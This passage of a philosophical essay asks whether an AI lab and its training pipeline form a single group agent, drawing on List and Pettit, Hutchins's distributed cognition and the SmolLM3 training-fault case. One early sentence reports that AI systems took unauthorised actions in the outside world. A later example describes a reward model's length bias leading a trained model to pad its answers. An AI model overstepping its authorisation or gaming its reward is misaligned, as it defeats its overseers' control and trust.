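# Whether an AI lab and its training pipeline together form one agent

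## The lab, the training pipeline and the conditions for being an agent

Philosophers and social theorists who study group agency ask whether an organised group of people, such as a company, court, church or state, can have beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. Such a group would be an agent in addition to its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the most systematic recent account of the idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that some groups are agents in this sense and many are not, and they offer conditions for telling them apart.

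An AI lab is an awkward case for the theory because it is unclear who or what is acting when the lab trains a model. The training pipeline is the sequence of data preparation, training, evaluation and release decisions that produces a model. It alternates between human decisions and computations that no person follows in detail. The actor could be the engineer who started the run, the company that employs her, or something larger made up of the staff and the software together. There may also be no single actor, only many people and programs each doing a part.

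The question has some bearing on responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported security incidents in which their systems took unauthorised actions in the outside world. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) states that nobody has ascribed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company as a whole or the developers who set up the testing environment.

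### One training cycle

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. People at the lab first collect text, code and images to train on, discard what they consider bad, and decide how much of each kind to include. They also choose a score, which in the first and usually longest phase of training measures how well the model predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it.

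The optimizer does the next part. This is the algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, that adjusts the parameters to improve the score, and it works on a small batch of data at a time. The training software measures the model's error on the batch. Then it computes, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter went up slightly; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. The optimizer moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form the rule is:

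new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The software repeats this until the planned data runs out or somebody stops the run. People choose the step size, or a schedule for it, but they could not choose the individual adjustments, because a large model has billions of parameters and the run has many steps.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment. Automated tests run on the checkpoints, and staff read the results. If the error jumps, they may go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the data that seems to have caused the jump, and continue training with smaller steps.

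A model that predicts text well is not yet very good at answering questions, so the lab changes the score used in training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons, and the reward model's scores become what the optimizer improves. Suppose the people making the comparisons slightly prefer long answers. The reward model then gives longer answers higher scores, and the optimizer produces a model that pads its answers. The score now differs from what the staff intended, and someone on the evaluation team has to notice and report the problem. Staff then have to correct it, perhaps by collecting new comparisons, adding a penalty for length, or returning to a checkpoint from before the padding began.

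At the end of a cycle, people decide whether to release the model, alter it, train it further or drop it, and they use what they learn in the next cycle. Labs also use AI research agents, which are language-model systems that plan, write code or run experiments. A research agent differs from the optimizer in that it works from a task that someone has described in writing and can choose among many ways of doing it, whereas the optimizer only applies its update rule.

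One could test for agency in the evaluation team, the company, the company plus its pipeline, or the pipeline without any people. The candidate system is whichever set of people and machines is being tested. A verdict on one candidate system may not apply to another, and switching between them mid-argument causes a fair amount of confusion.

### What an agent has to have

List and Pettit work with a functional conception of agency, one that looks at what a system does and leaves open what it is made of. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets it out, they treat three conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient:

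1. The system has representational states, which register how things are. These are beliefs in a broad sense.
2. It has motivational states, which specify how things are to be. These are desires or goals, again in a broad sense.
3. It has the capacity to process these states and to act on them in its environment.

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) uses the example of a small robot whose one goal is to keep objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table and register whether each glass, cup or bottle is standing or lying down. When the robot finds a bottle on its side, it moves to the bottle on wheels, grasps it and lifts it with levers, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. That is enough for agency on this account. Pettit deliberately keeps the requirements low, so an agent can have a single goal and needs neither consciousness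 nor language.

Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it turns reliably to face the sun. It lacks the robot's flexibility. The robot keeps to its goal across significantly different situations and changes its behaviour to suit them, while the sunflower adjusts only to the angle of the sun.

By that standard, the optimizer alone looks more like the sunflower. It has something like a target and something like a measure of its current position, but everything it does follows from one rule. If a run breaks down, a plain optimizer keeps applying the rule to useless numbers until a person, or a program that a person wrote, intervenes. (Some optimizers adapt the size of their own steps, so the distinction is not perfectly sharp.) The lab and its pipeline together could still be an agent. An animal is an agent even though, as Pettit notes, its cells are not,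 and a system with an inflexible part may still be flexible as a whole. The staff who restart the run could supply the adjustment that the optimizer lacks.

An agent also needs rational unity, which means that its beliefs, goals and actions fit one another and that misfits tend to get corrected. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* lists the three kinds of standard that List and Pettit apply.

| Kind of fit | What it requires | How a lab could fall short |
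|---|---|---|
| Attitudes with facts | Beliefs are true, as far as possible | The records show the test questions as absent from the training data, and they are in it |
| Attitudes with one another | Beliefs and goals are consistent | The lab accepts a report that a model is unsafe, and also accepts a launch plan that takes its safety for granted |
| Attitudes with action | Someone acts as the beliefs and goals require | Policy forbids release before a certain test, and the model goes out without it |

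A lapse of this sort does not stop a system from being an agent. Pettit's robot is still an agent if it misjudges a bottle's position in bad light or knocks a glass off the table while trying to right it, because an agent has to be reliable only under normal conditions. For a lab, what happens after the lapse is therefore more informative. The lab has some of the unity an agent needs if the contradiction between the report and the launch plan comes to light and someone has the job of resolving it, and less if both documents stay in force for a year because no one compares them.

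### The intentional stance, and whether group agents are real

We can't establish whether a company has beliefs by looking inside it, so List and Pettit use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett describes this stance as a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The person using it attributes beliefs and desires to the system, works out what it would be rational for the system to do given them, and predicts that it will do that. Dennett counts any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

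Moen uses a computer to illustrate two other strategies. Someone who presses the L key and expects an L on the screen is taking the design stance, because she assumes the machine will work as designed. Someone who predicts that no L will appear because water has got into the keyboard is taking the physical stance, reasoning from the state of the components. When the computer is playing chess, neither stance is practical. It makes more sense to assume that it knows the rules and is trying to win, and to ask what a good player would do next.

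All three stances are useful in a lab. A sudden jump in the error may come from a faulty chip, which an engineer can find only by taking the physical stance. The training code may contain a routine that discards damaged batches, and an engineer who knows about it can predict from the design stance that the run will recover. The intentional stance is the easiest way to predict whether the lab will go back to a checkpoint or start again from nothing. We suppose that the lab wants a finished model by the spring and believes that a fresh start would take too long. It is an open question whether there is anything that has this desire and this belief.

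Dennett's criterion is generous enough to cover a thermostat. As Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, one can say that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this. Bennett adds a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and saying "it is looking for food" shows what those behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological account is unlikely to do. Talk of wanting unifies nothing in the thermostat's case, since one mechanism already covers every instance. The condition is useful for a training pipeline too, because calling a behaviour a goal adds nothing if the same line of code accounts for every instance of it.

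List argues that group agents are real, which goes further than saying that the stance is useful. His first premise is that the best theories of the social world represent certain organised collectives as agents with goals, and could not otherwise make sense of what those collectives do. His second is that if the best theories of some domain cannot do without a thing, there is good reason to count it as real. For example, when a firm leaves an unprofitable market, its goal of making a profit explains the exit, and would explain it even if the firm had a different board and sales force. That is hard to see from a history of who said what in which meeting, however complete.

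One objection is that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors, for example, can navigate by supposing that the stars turn around the earth. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez makes a version of this objection to corporate agency. According to Fourie, Velasquez distinguishes intrinsic intentionality from "as-if" intentionality. Persons have the intrinsic kind because each has a conscious mind that literally contains beliefs and purposes. A collection of people can have only the as-if kind, which people ascribe to it by analogy or by decree, as when the law directs courts to treat a company as though it had intentions.

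List replies that the objection holds groups to a standard nobody applies elsewhere. Physicists count electrons as real because every good theory of matter needs them, and no further proof is available. A turning sky fails this test because astronomy explains the apparent motion of the stars better without one. List does not claim that groups are conscious. His definition of an agent requires states that play the role of beliefs and goals, and those states can exist without being felt.

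This seems a good answer to Velasquez for anyone who accepts the functional definition, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks belief requires a conscious mind. In either case it depends entirely on the first premise, which has drawn the most damaging criticism of List and Pettit. Moen argues that members of a group often have reason to vote against their real opinions on minor points so as to get their way on major ones. The group can then end up with false beliefs that are explained by its members' incentives but make no sense as the beliefs of a rational agent. Treating the group as an agent would make prediction worse. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) contests a different step. List and Pettit conclude that one cannot predict facts about a group from facts about its members, partly because a group must often believe what few of its members believe. The paper rejects this inference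 as invalid. A group agent might then be real but redundant, in that someone who knew enough about the members would not need to refer to it. The dispute continues in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which contrasts the theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals align their intentions, and whose subtitle asks whether groups really exist.

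A general argument therefore can't show that a given lab is an agent. Someone who claims that it is needs to point to something the lab did that we could predict by treating it as one agent, but would miss or find needlessly hard to see if we described the people and programs separately.

### Acting together without becoming an agent

People do many things together without forming a group agent. In Pettit's example, a crowd on a beach sees a child in trouble in the water. Nobody can manage the rescue alone, but it is obvious to all of them that they could form a human chain, and each can see that enough others will join in. They save the child. This is joint action, in which several agents act on shared intentions without creating a further agent. Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people's ordinary capacity to plan their own activity over time, with certain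 further elements, is enough to explain joint action. Margaret Gilbert explains it by a joint commitment, which makes the participants a "plural subject" and gives each of them the standing to rebuke another who drops out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*, she disavows any entity over and above the individuals.

Pettit's reason for denying that the crowd is an agent is worth keeping in mind for labs. We can't tell from anything about the crowd as such what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if its members had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan those particular people would have come up with.

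A village tennis club is a group agent. It has a committee, a treasurer, a set of rules and the purpose of keeping the courts in use. If the courts flood, we can predict fairly well that the committee will meet, look at the budget, move the matches and discuss drainage. Even if the whole committee changes over ten years, the club will still handle a flood in much the same way. It has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans, and it adjusts its attitudes to new circumstances whoever holds the posts.

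Loose coordination can produce a definite result that nobody intends. People crossing a lawn, for example, wear a path into it because each walker takes the line where the grass is already thin and thins it further. The walkers influence one another, but none of them intends a path, and they don't form a group that could want one. A training pipeline could work this way without anyone noticing. The people comparing answers want to finish their batch, the optimizer raises the score, the evaluation team looks for failures, and the product team has a deadline to meet. Together they could produce a model with a marked character, and observers might wrongly infer that something intended it.

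A lab can show all of these patterns in one week. Four engineers who stay up to rescue a failing run resemble the crowd on the beach, while a release board with standing rules is closer to the tennis club. If one director made every decision and everyone else carried them out, the lab might be better described as one powerful individual with a large staff than as a group agent, a possibility Pettit raises about groups under a single dictator.

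The theory also has to be extended before it can apply to a training pipeline. Pettit defines group agency as something that human beings exercise when they combine. He requires that members knowingly go along with the parts the group gives them, whether or not they had much choice about joining, and an optimizer does not do this. List is more permissive, and Fourie reads him as holding that biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all realise agency. On that view, a mixed system of people and machines could be an agent, but it doesn't follow that any existing lab is one.

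Distributed cognition is the related view that a cognitive process can run across several people and their instruments. Its usual source is Edwin Hutchins's studies of navigation teams. The view concerns how thinking gets done, so a lab's staff and software could work out an answer together without forming an agent that believes it.

### The order of the tests

Someone judging a particular lab can apply the tests in the following order, since each leans on what the one before turned up.

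1. Trace how information passes between the staff and the machines. Where a test result never reaches anyone who could act on it, there is a gap that no talk of a single agent will close.
2. Settle what belongs to the candidate system, and in what capacity. The optimizer, the reward model and the AI research agents might be members of the group, parts of it as cells are parts of an animal, or merely tools that the members use.
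3. Look for representational and motivational states of the whole: something the lab as such holds to be true or pursues, and that goes on guiding what happens when the individuals change.
4. Check that the system's judgements cohere, and find out what happens when they do not.
5. Compare a one-agent model, which predicts the whole system's behaviour by treating it as a single pursuer of one goal, with a many-agent model that gives each person and program aims of its own. If the many-agent model predicts the lab's decisions just as well with no more effort, List's first premise fails for that lab.

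## Tracing how information passes between staff and machines

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed a method for following information through a group of people and their equipment. Psychologists usually study how one person's mind stores and transforms information. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies how two pilots and their instruments do this as a single system, following each representation as it moves from one person or device to the next.

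A representation is anything that carries information about something else, such as a spoken number, a pencil line or the position of a needle on a dial. Hutchins calls these "representational states", a term that List and Pettit reserve for beliefs in the broad sense. A pencil line on a chart is a representational state in Hutchins's sense even if no system believes anything because of it, so a trail of representations does not by itself amount to a belief held by the whole system.

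The method has a practical advantage in that an observer in a cockpit can see and hear most of what passes between the pilots and the instruments, while a psychologist has to infer what is in a person's head. Hutchins notes how long each representation lasts, who has access to it, and what people make from it next. He flew as an observer on more than 100 airline flights, and he had earlier gone to sea with the US Navy. He traces *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) to a day in November 1980 on the bridge of a ship bound for Seattle, which he had boarded to study the steam plant crew.

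### Fixing a ship's position

Much of the book concerns the USS *Palau*, a helicopter carrier, as its crew brings it through San Diego harbour. Close to land the crew has to plot the ship's position again and again. According to Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, up to ten people take part, and they usually repeat the cycle every three minutes:

1. At a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. They look through an alidade, a telescopic sight that displays the landmark's direction on a compass scale.
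2. They read the directions, or bearings, over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge.
3. The recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor-like tool and draws a line on the chart through the landmark.
5. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it.

Two lines would be enough to fix the ship's position. The third is a check, since a large triangle formed by the three lines is a sign that one of the bearings is wrong. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the crew periodically compares the plotted position with radar and satellite readings.

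Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins's remark that "Each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". The bearing taker has to find a lighthouse, read a number at the right moment and avoid talking over anyone else, but he does not have to know where the ship is. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, the philosopher Ronald Giere points out that only the navigator, and perhaps an assistant, knows the position until one of them tells the others. Rank also matters, because the navigator must be able to give orders to the people taking the sightings.

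The representations also differ in how long they last. Each new reading on a gauge replaces the old one, while the chart keeps a permanent record, as *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes. The crew can later use the chart to find where the ship was at ten o'clock, even though the spoken numbers are gone.

During Hutchins's observations, a major mechanical failure forced the team to divide up its work in a new way. The sailors improvised and soon settled into a new routine. Pettit's table-tidying robot counts as an agent partly because it adjusts in this way, so the episode is some evidence for treating the team as an agent. But several resourceful sailors, each adjusting to his neighbours, could produce the same result.

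### Setting the landing speeds

Hutchins's cockpit example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must change the wing's shape by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each wing shape has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilots need these speeds late in the flight, when they are busy, so they prepare them 25 to 30 minutes before landing.

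One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. The non-flying pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a panel, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet of cards to the one for 122,000. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. Neither pilot has to calculate the speeds, because each card lists them for a given weight.

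The non-flying pilot posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot repeats them. Each then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, along the rim of his airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128. The speeds are now on a card, on two dials and probably in two memories. If the non-flying pilot has picked the wrong card, either pilot can catch the mistake by checking the weight display a few inches above the card.

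Ten or fifteen minutes later the aircraft slows and the needle drops towards the marker at 227. The flying pilot asks for the slats. The other pilot should check that the speed is right for the change before moving the lever to the matching label. On the final approach both use another marker, an orange one set to the target speed. At 500 feet the non-flying pilot calls out, for example, "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means 500 feet above the field, 4 knots too fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. After that he speaks up whenever the speed is more than 5 knots off. He can tell without subtracting by looking at whether the needle points at the base of the orange marker, which is about ten knots wide. An engineer told Hutchins that the specification for a similar dial on Boeing aircraft didn't set the width of the base, and the pilots had found a use for it that the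 designers hadn't intended.

The markers let pilots see whether a needle is near a mark, which is easier than remembering and comparing numbers. Hutchins concludes that they do not improve any pilot's memory. He therefore says the cockpit remembers the speeds, meaning the system creates a representation, saves it and uses it to organise what happens later.

Hutchins makes a good case that the equipment changes what each pilot has to do. His claim that the cockpit *remembers* depends on his definition of memory, under which a kitchen with a shopping list on the door also remembers. His account is also deliberately stylised and follows an airline's operations manual, so it describes a landing in which everyone does the job properly. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* accepts that studying the crew and instruments together is better than studying pilots one by one, but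 argues that Hutchins's paper falls short of describing the cockpit system.

### A fault in a training run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, in enough detail for a similar trace. The staff trained it for nearly a month on 11 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). They used 48 machines containing 384 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. The playbook counts time from the launch and gives no calendar dates, but the run was over by 8 July 2025, when the company announced the model in *SmolLM3* (2025).

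The staff watched dashboards that showed the temperature, memory use and workload of the GPUs, and software sent alerts about hardware problems to the team's chat. The staff also tracked throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. They ran benchmarks on checkpoints and compared the scores with those of earlier models.

Within hours of the first launch, throughput dropped sharply. The staff saw in the monitoring data that the drops coincided with slow disk reads. Shared storage was nearly full and kept removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset, which the system then had to fetch back. The staff copied the data to the disks inside each machine, but sharp drops continued, this time with normal hardware readings. They could reproduce the drops on any single machine, which ruled out a broken component. When they cut the planned number of training steps from about 3 million to 32,000,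 the drops shrank. That led them to the program that supplied the data, which was building an index that grew with the number of steps. They replaced it with the program they had used for the previous model, SmolLM2.

The error curve then looked noisier. This reminded the team of a fault from a few years earlier, when software had shuffled the documents but not the pieces of text within a batch. They checked and found that the replacement program read each document's pieces in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the pieces, which took about an hour, and launched again.

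Training looked normal for two days. The staff expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second, which must be a figure for each GPU, because 384 GPUs at that rate process roughly 450 billion tokens a day and reach a trillion in a little over two days. At about a trillion tokens, benchmark scores showed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point in training, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and a poorer data mixture. SmolLM3's error was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than they should have.

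The staff had already tested each change to the model's design and data, so they looked for something they had not tested. The most obvious candidate was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's layers between GPUs, because SmolLM3 needed two GPUs and SmolLM2 had fitted on one. They had overlooked it because the earlier trial runs of the three-billion-parameter model had also used it and their results made sense. Those results could look normal despite a fault in tensor parallelism, since the fault would affect both sides of each comparison.

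To test their suspicion, Hugging Face's staff trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and data, once split across pairs of GPUs and once without splitting. The split version had consistently higher error and lower scores. They compared the two models' parameters and traced the problem to the random seed, the number software uses to generate the random starting parameters. Both GPUs in a pair were using the same seed, so the two parts of the model started with correlated values. The staff fixed this by adding each GPU's position in its group to the seed. When they repeated the comparison, the difference was gone. Two more trial runs at full size also went as expected. Hugging Face says the team found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap.

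The team then discarded a trillion tokens of training, about 9% of the planned total, and restarted. Continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

| Step | Information that mattered | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The same seed for both GPUs in a pair | A file of training code |
| First two days | Parameters developing from a bad start | GPU memory, which the optimizer updated |
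| One trillion tokens | Benchmark scores for a checkpoint | Files that the staff read |
| Comparison | SmolLM2's performance at the same point | Checkpoints saved from the earlier project |
| Suspicion | Which components nobody had tested in isolation | The staff's heads, with trial results in files |
| Test | Error and scores with and without splitting | Files from two small runs |
| Diagnosis | Why the shared seed slowed learning | The staff's heads |
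| Repair | A different seed for each GPU | The corrected code |
| Restart | The decision to discard the run, then new parameters | The staff's heads, then GPU memory |

The optimizer worked with the effects of the fault for two days but could not detect the fault. Its rule uses the error on the current batch and does not compare the model with another at the same stage of training. The hardware alerts did not help either, because the hardware was working. People found the fault by comparing the new scores with those of old checkpoints that somebody had kept. If the SmolLM2 team had deleted its intermediate checkpoints, the staff might well have trained on all 11 trillion tokens and ended up with a mediocre model and no explanation.

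The playbook was written afterwards to teach other teams, and it describes these episodes as things "we" noticed and did. It is therefore poor evidence of which people saw the problem, suspected the splitting or had the authority to restart. The group may have been small, since Hugging Face thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3.

An observer in the room could learn things that logs and documents would miss. Blomberg describes a study by the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff of a control room on the London Underground. The two people working there constantly watched each other out of the corner of the eye, and each made their own actions easy for the other to follow. At an AI lab, an engineer might similarly learn from a colleague's face that a training run is in trouble.

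A trace also needs a rule for what to leave out. Giere illustrates this with a particle accelerator he observed at Indiana University in the 1980s. It ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, but nobody would count the mine as part of the system that gathered the data. His rule is to include whatever affects the specific quality of the output and leave out whatever merely makes an output possible. By this rule, the trace of SmolLM3 includes the random seed, which changed the resulting model, but not the power supply. The overfull storage is closer to the power supply, because it delayed the run without changing the model.

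### Giere's objection

Giere thinks it is a mistake to ask which person at a particle accelerator was gathering the data, since the machine, detectors, computers and staff did it together. But he objects to calling such a system an agent. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Giere, 2006), he argues that the humans in it are the only sources of agency.

The main example in Giere's *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003) is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its detectors capture light from distant galaxies, its computers process the signal, satellites relay it to the ground, and more computers turn it into images that scientists interpret. No group of people could produce such knowledge without the equipment. Giere accepts that cognition is spread across the people and the instruments, but he sees no need for a distributed mind or consciousness, and he treats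 the agency involved as ordinary human agency.

Giere supports this with a simpler example, which Vaesen recounts in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*. A person with a desktop computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers far faster than the person alone. The pair performs a cognitive task, but it would be odd to say that the pair forgot the answer, and odder still to say that it regretted forgetting. Giere thinks specialists may extend the word "cognition" as they see fit, since it is mainly their word, but he would keep the everyday words "know" and "believe" for people.

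The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied physics experiments at CERN that lasted for years and involved hundreds of people, and concluded that the experiment had replaced the individual scientist as the one who knows. Giere does not accept this, and suggests speaking impersonally instead, as in "these experiments indicate that p". We can likewise say that SmolLM3's benchmark scores indicated a fault and that the staff came to know of it, without adding that Hugging Face and its GPUs jointly knew.

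### Vaesen's reply

Vaesen thinks that Giere cannot stop there. His argument starts from the way engineers divide a system's function into the functions of its parts. He divides Hubble's like this:

produce knowledge = capture data → transmit data → put data in readable form → turn data into knowledge

In a proper division no part does the whole job. The parts of a watch enable it to keep time, but none of them keeps time alone. Suppose, with Giere, that only a human being can turn data into knowledge. Then, says Vaesen, the last step *is* the production of knowledge, and the scientist performs all of it. There are now two systems. The telescope produces data, and the scientist uses the data to produce knowledge:

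(capture → transmit → put in readable form) → (turn into knowledge)

This is the traditional picture, in which instruments supply evidence and people think, and Giere had set out to replace it.

I don't think the argument works as it stands, because the last step in a process can give the product its status without producing all of it. A judge's signature turns a draft into a court order, but someone still had to write the draft. Vaesen's better point is that depending on something does not make it part of you. We depend on sunlight to see but don't count the sun as part of our visual system, so Giere needs a reason to treat the telescope differently.

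Vaesen says we could accept that instruments can produce knowledge without people, or we could redefine knowledge as merely correct data. He advises instead that we keep explaining science through individual thinkers rather than group minds until someone shows that the distributed view explains more. He grants that Lisa Osbeck and Nancy Nersessian have applied the distributed view to biomedical engineering, but says this proves only that it can be applied.

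Giere (2011) replies to Vaesen in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*. He argues that Vaesen relies on a principle of parity between people and artefacts, that Vaesen has misread this principle, and that the principle is false anyway. Giere holds that scientific cognition extends beyond human beings but remains centred on them.

Feedback between staff and machines doesn't make them one agent, though it might seem to support that view. Two chess players respond to each other's moves and are still two agents. In Vaesen's version of Hubble, the diagram ends with the scientist. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the staff used their conclusion to correct the seed and start a new run, which produced new scores for them to read.

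### Giving agency to the whole

Hutchins describes the whole system as having mental abilities. Blomberg finds him crediting the navigation team with perception, memory, error detection and even confirmation bias. When colleagues asked whether this was a metaphor, Hutchins said it was not. He argues that computers imitated organised human work, in which people manipulated symbols according to rules, and that psychologists then took the computer as their model of the mind. On his account, the language of computation described groups correctly before anyone applied it to individuals. The sociologist Bruno Latour agrees in his review and goes further, claiming that it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute".

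Blomberg separates two claims that Hutchins treats as one: that a crew and its instruments carry out a computation, and that they have a form of agency. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and Blomberg shows that a popular argument from the first to the second fails. On that argument, parts belong to one system if they exchange a lot of information, and the system's boundary falls where the flow narrows. The ship's navigation team hardly counts as a single system by this measure, because the line between the bearing takers and the bridge carries only a few numbers.

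In a training pipeline, the staff and the software exchange far less information than the software processes internally. At each of about three million steps, the software computes a gradient for each of SmolLM3's three billion parameters. The staff see a few curves and a list of scores, and occasionally change a file in response. If narrow connections mark boundaries, then there is a boundary between the staff and the optimizer.

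The philosopher Robert Rupert, whose objection Blomberg discusses, argues that group agency is redundant even where the work is closely organised. On his view, the marks on a chart are public symbols that cause beliefs in the people who read them. Such critics can say that only the plotter knows the ship's position, and that a group agent would add nothing to a full account of the people and their messages. Moen and others make much the same objection to List and Pettit.

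Blomberg offers a tentative way round this problem. If a system computes with representations that affect its behaviour but that no member uses as representations, an account of the members' own thoughts would leave something out. Treating the whole as a kind of agent might then help to explain what it does. Such representations are hard to find on the *Palau*, because someone saw or heard nearly all the information on the ship, but they are easy to find in a training run, where nobody reads the parameters one by one or could say what most of them stand for.

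This makes the suggestion more promising for labs than for ships, but also rather too permissive. A company's payroll software computes intermediate values that no employee sees, but installing it doesn't make the company any more of an agent. To make a lab more of an agent, hidden representations would have to guide the conduct of the whole system as beliefs do. In the SmolLM3 case they did not, at least in dealing with the fault. The decision to restart came from benchmark scores and a line of code, which people could read.

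### From a trace to a verdict

Tracing is most decisive when it finds a break in the flow of information, such as a safety report that nobody with power over the release can open. At Hugging Face, by contrast, a benchmark score reached people who could stop the run, and they stopped it.

An unbroken path is much weaker evidence of agency, because the analyst has usually supplied the goal in advance. According to Blomberg, Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers, remarked that the method suits highly structured systems to which one can attribute an overall goal. Hutchins could take the goals from the Navy and from airline manuals. In the playbook, people decided to build a small open model, and every later step makes sense as a means to that. The path of a benchmark score would look the same whether the lab wanted a good model, only its director did, or everyone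 involved just wanted to keep their job.

We also can't learn from one trace what would have happened with different people. Hugging Face regularly compares new checkpoints with old ones as part of monitoring, so a new team that kept up the practice would have had a fair chance of noticing that SmolLM3 was behind. But the team recognised the shuffling fault from a problem it had met years before. If those engineers had left, nobody might have understood the noisy curve. Only the checkpoint routine resembles the tennis club's way of dealing with a flood. To find out how much of a lab is like that, an investigator would have to trace several faults, preferably some from before and some from after a change of staff.

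## Deciding whether the machines are members, parts or tools

Hugging Face's staff threw away a trillion tokens of training and restarted the SmolLM3 run. One could describe this as people correcting a machine or as a system of people and machines correcting itself. The choice depends on where the system ends and what the machines do inside it.

### Four candidate systems

Most labs contain at least four candidate systems worth testing, and the same event looks different in each.

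| Candidate system | What a benchmark score is | What restarting a run is |
|---|---|---|
| The research team alone | An observation of something outside the team | An action on something outside the team |
| The team plus the optimizer | A message inside the system | A self-correction |
| The team, the optimizer and the AI research agents | A message that an agent may read before any person does | A self-correction that an agent may have proposed |
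| The whole company | A report from one department | A decision about one project's budget and schedule |

Where we draw the system's boundary affects how it meets List and Pettit's third condition, that an agent acts in its environment. If the system is only the research team, it meets the condition whenever someone edits a training file, because the training software is outside the team. If the system includes the training software, editing the file is more like changing one's mind. The system then has to meet the condition by acting on something else, for instance by publishing the model or ordering more GPUs.

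Whether a group counts as an agent can also depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a research team finds that its new model gives dangerous medical advice when people write to it in Welsh. The team stops preparing the release and starts on a repair. Meanwhile the product managers, who haven't seen the report, announce the model for April. The team has a belief and acts on it, but the company has no settled view of whether the model is ready. If nobody ever reconciles the two plans, the company is a poor candidate for an agent. In other cases the company is a better candidate than the team. A team whose staff change every few months may have no goals beyond those of its current members, while the company around it has standing rules that survive the turnover, as the tennis club does.

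Including machines in the candidate system can also change the result. Suppose the lab's research agents plan each night's experiments and the staff read a one-page summary in the morning. The reason for running a particular experiment may then be in an agent's notes without any of the staff knowing it. In that case, we can explain the experiment only if the candidate system includes the agents. Including the optimizer doesn't help, because it played no part in choosing the experiment.

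"The whole company" can mean just the staff and directors, or it can include the machines as well. Anyone judging whether the company is an agent has to say which they mean before looking for beliefs and goals. Otherwise they can too easily find a belief in one system and a goal in another, and credit both to a third.

### Three roles

A machine inside the boundary can have one of three roles. A member is an agent that helps form the group's attitudes. A part performs a function the whole needs in order to have its attitudes. A tool is something an existing agent uses.

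In the tennis club, the treasurer is a member and the lawn mower is a tool. The minute book is arguably a part, because the club's standing decisions are whatever the book records, and a new committee reads it to find out what the club has resolved. But the book isn't a member, because it isn't an agent.

The difficult distinction is between parts and tools. Vaesen's point that depending on something doesn't make it part of you applies here too, because the definition, read literally, makes a telescope part of any group of astronomers that relies on it. It helps to ask whether there is already an agent that could start using the thing, judge how well it works and stop using it. Astronomers can do this with a telescope, but a brain can't do it with its neurons, because without them there is no agent to do the judging.

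Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, discuss a similar distinction for single people, which they take from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. If A is a person and E is a device, there are two ways to combine them:

- A[E] is an extended agent, one agent with a device built into how it thinks.
- A+E is a collective agent, made of two things that work together.

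Their example of an extended agent is a taxi driver who always has a navigation app running. She gets around the city very well with the app but would be hopeless without it. The driver and the app do not collaborate, because the app isn't autonomous. A delivery robot is autonomous, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

Telakivi and colleagues add a caution that also applies to labs. The driver's thinking may depend on the app, and may even partly consist of what the app does, but whether the app is part of the driver *as an agent* is a separate question. The answer depends on how she acts with the app, such as whether she is in control or the app is manipulating her. A trace like the one for SmolLM3 can show that a lab's thinking depends on its machines, but not whether those machines are members, parts or tools.

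### Three criteria, applied to the optimizer

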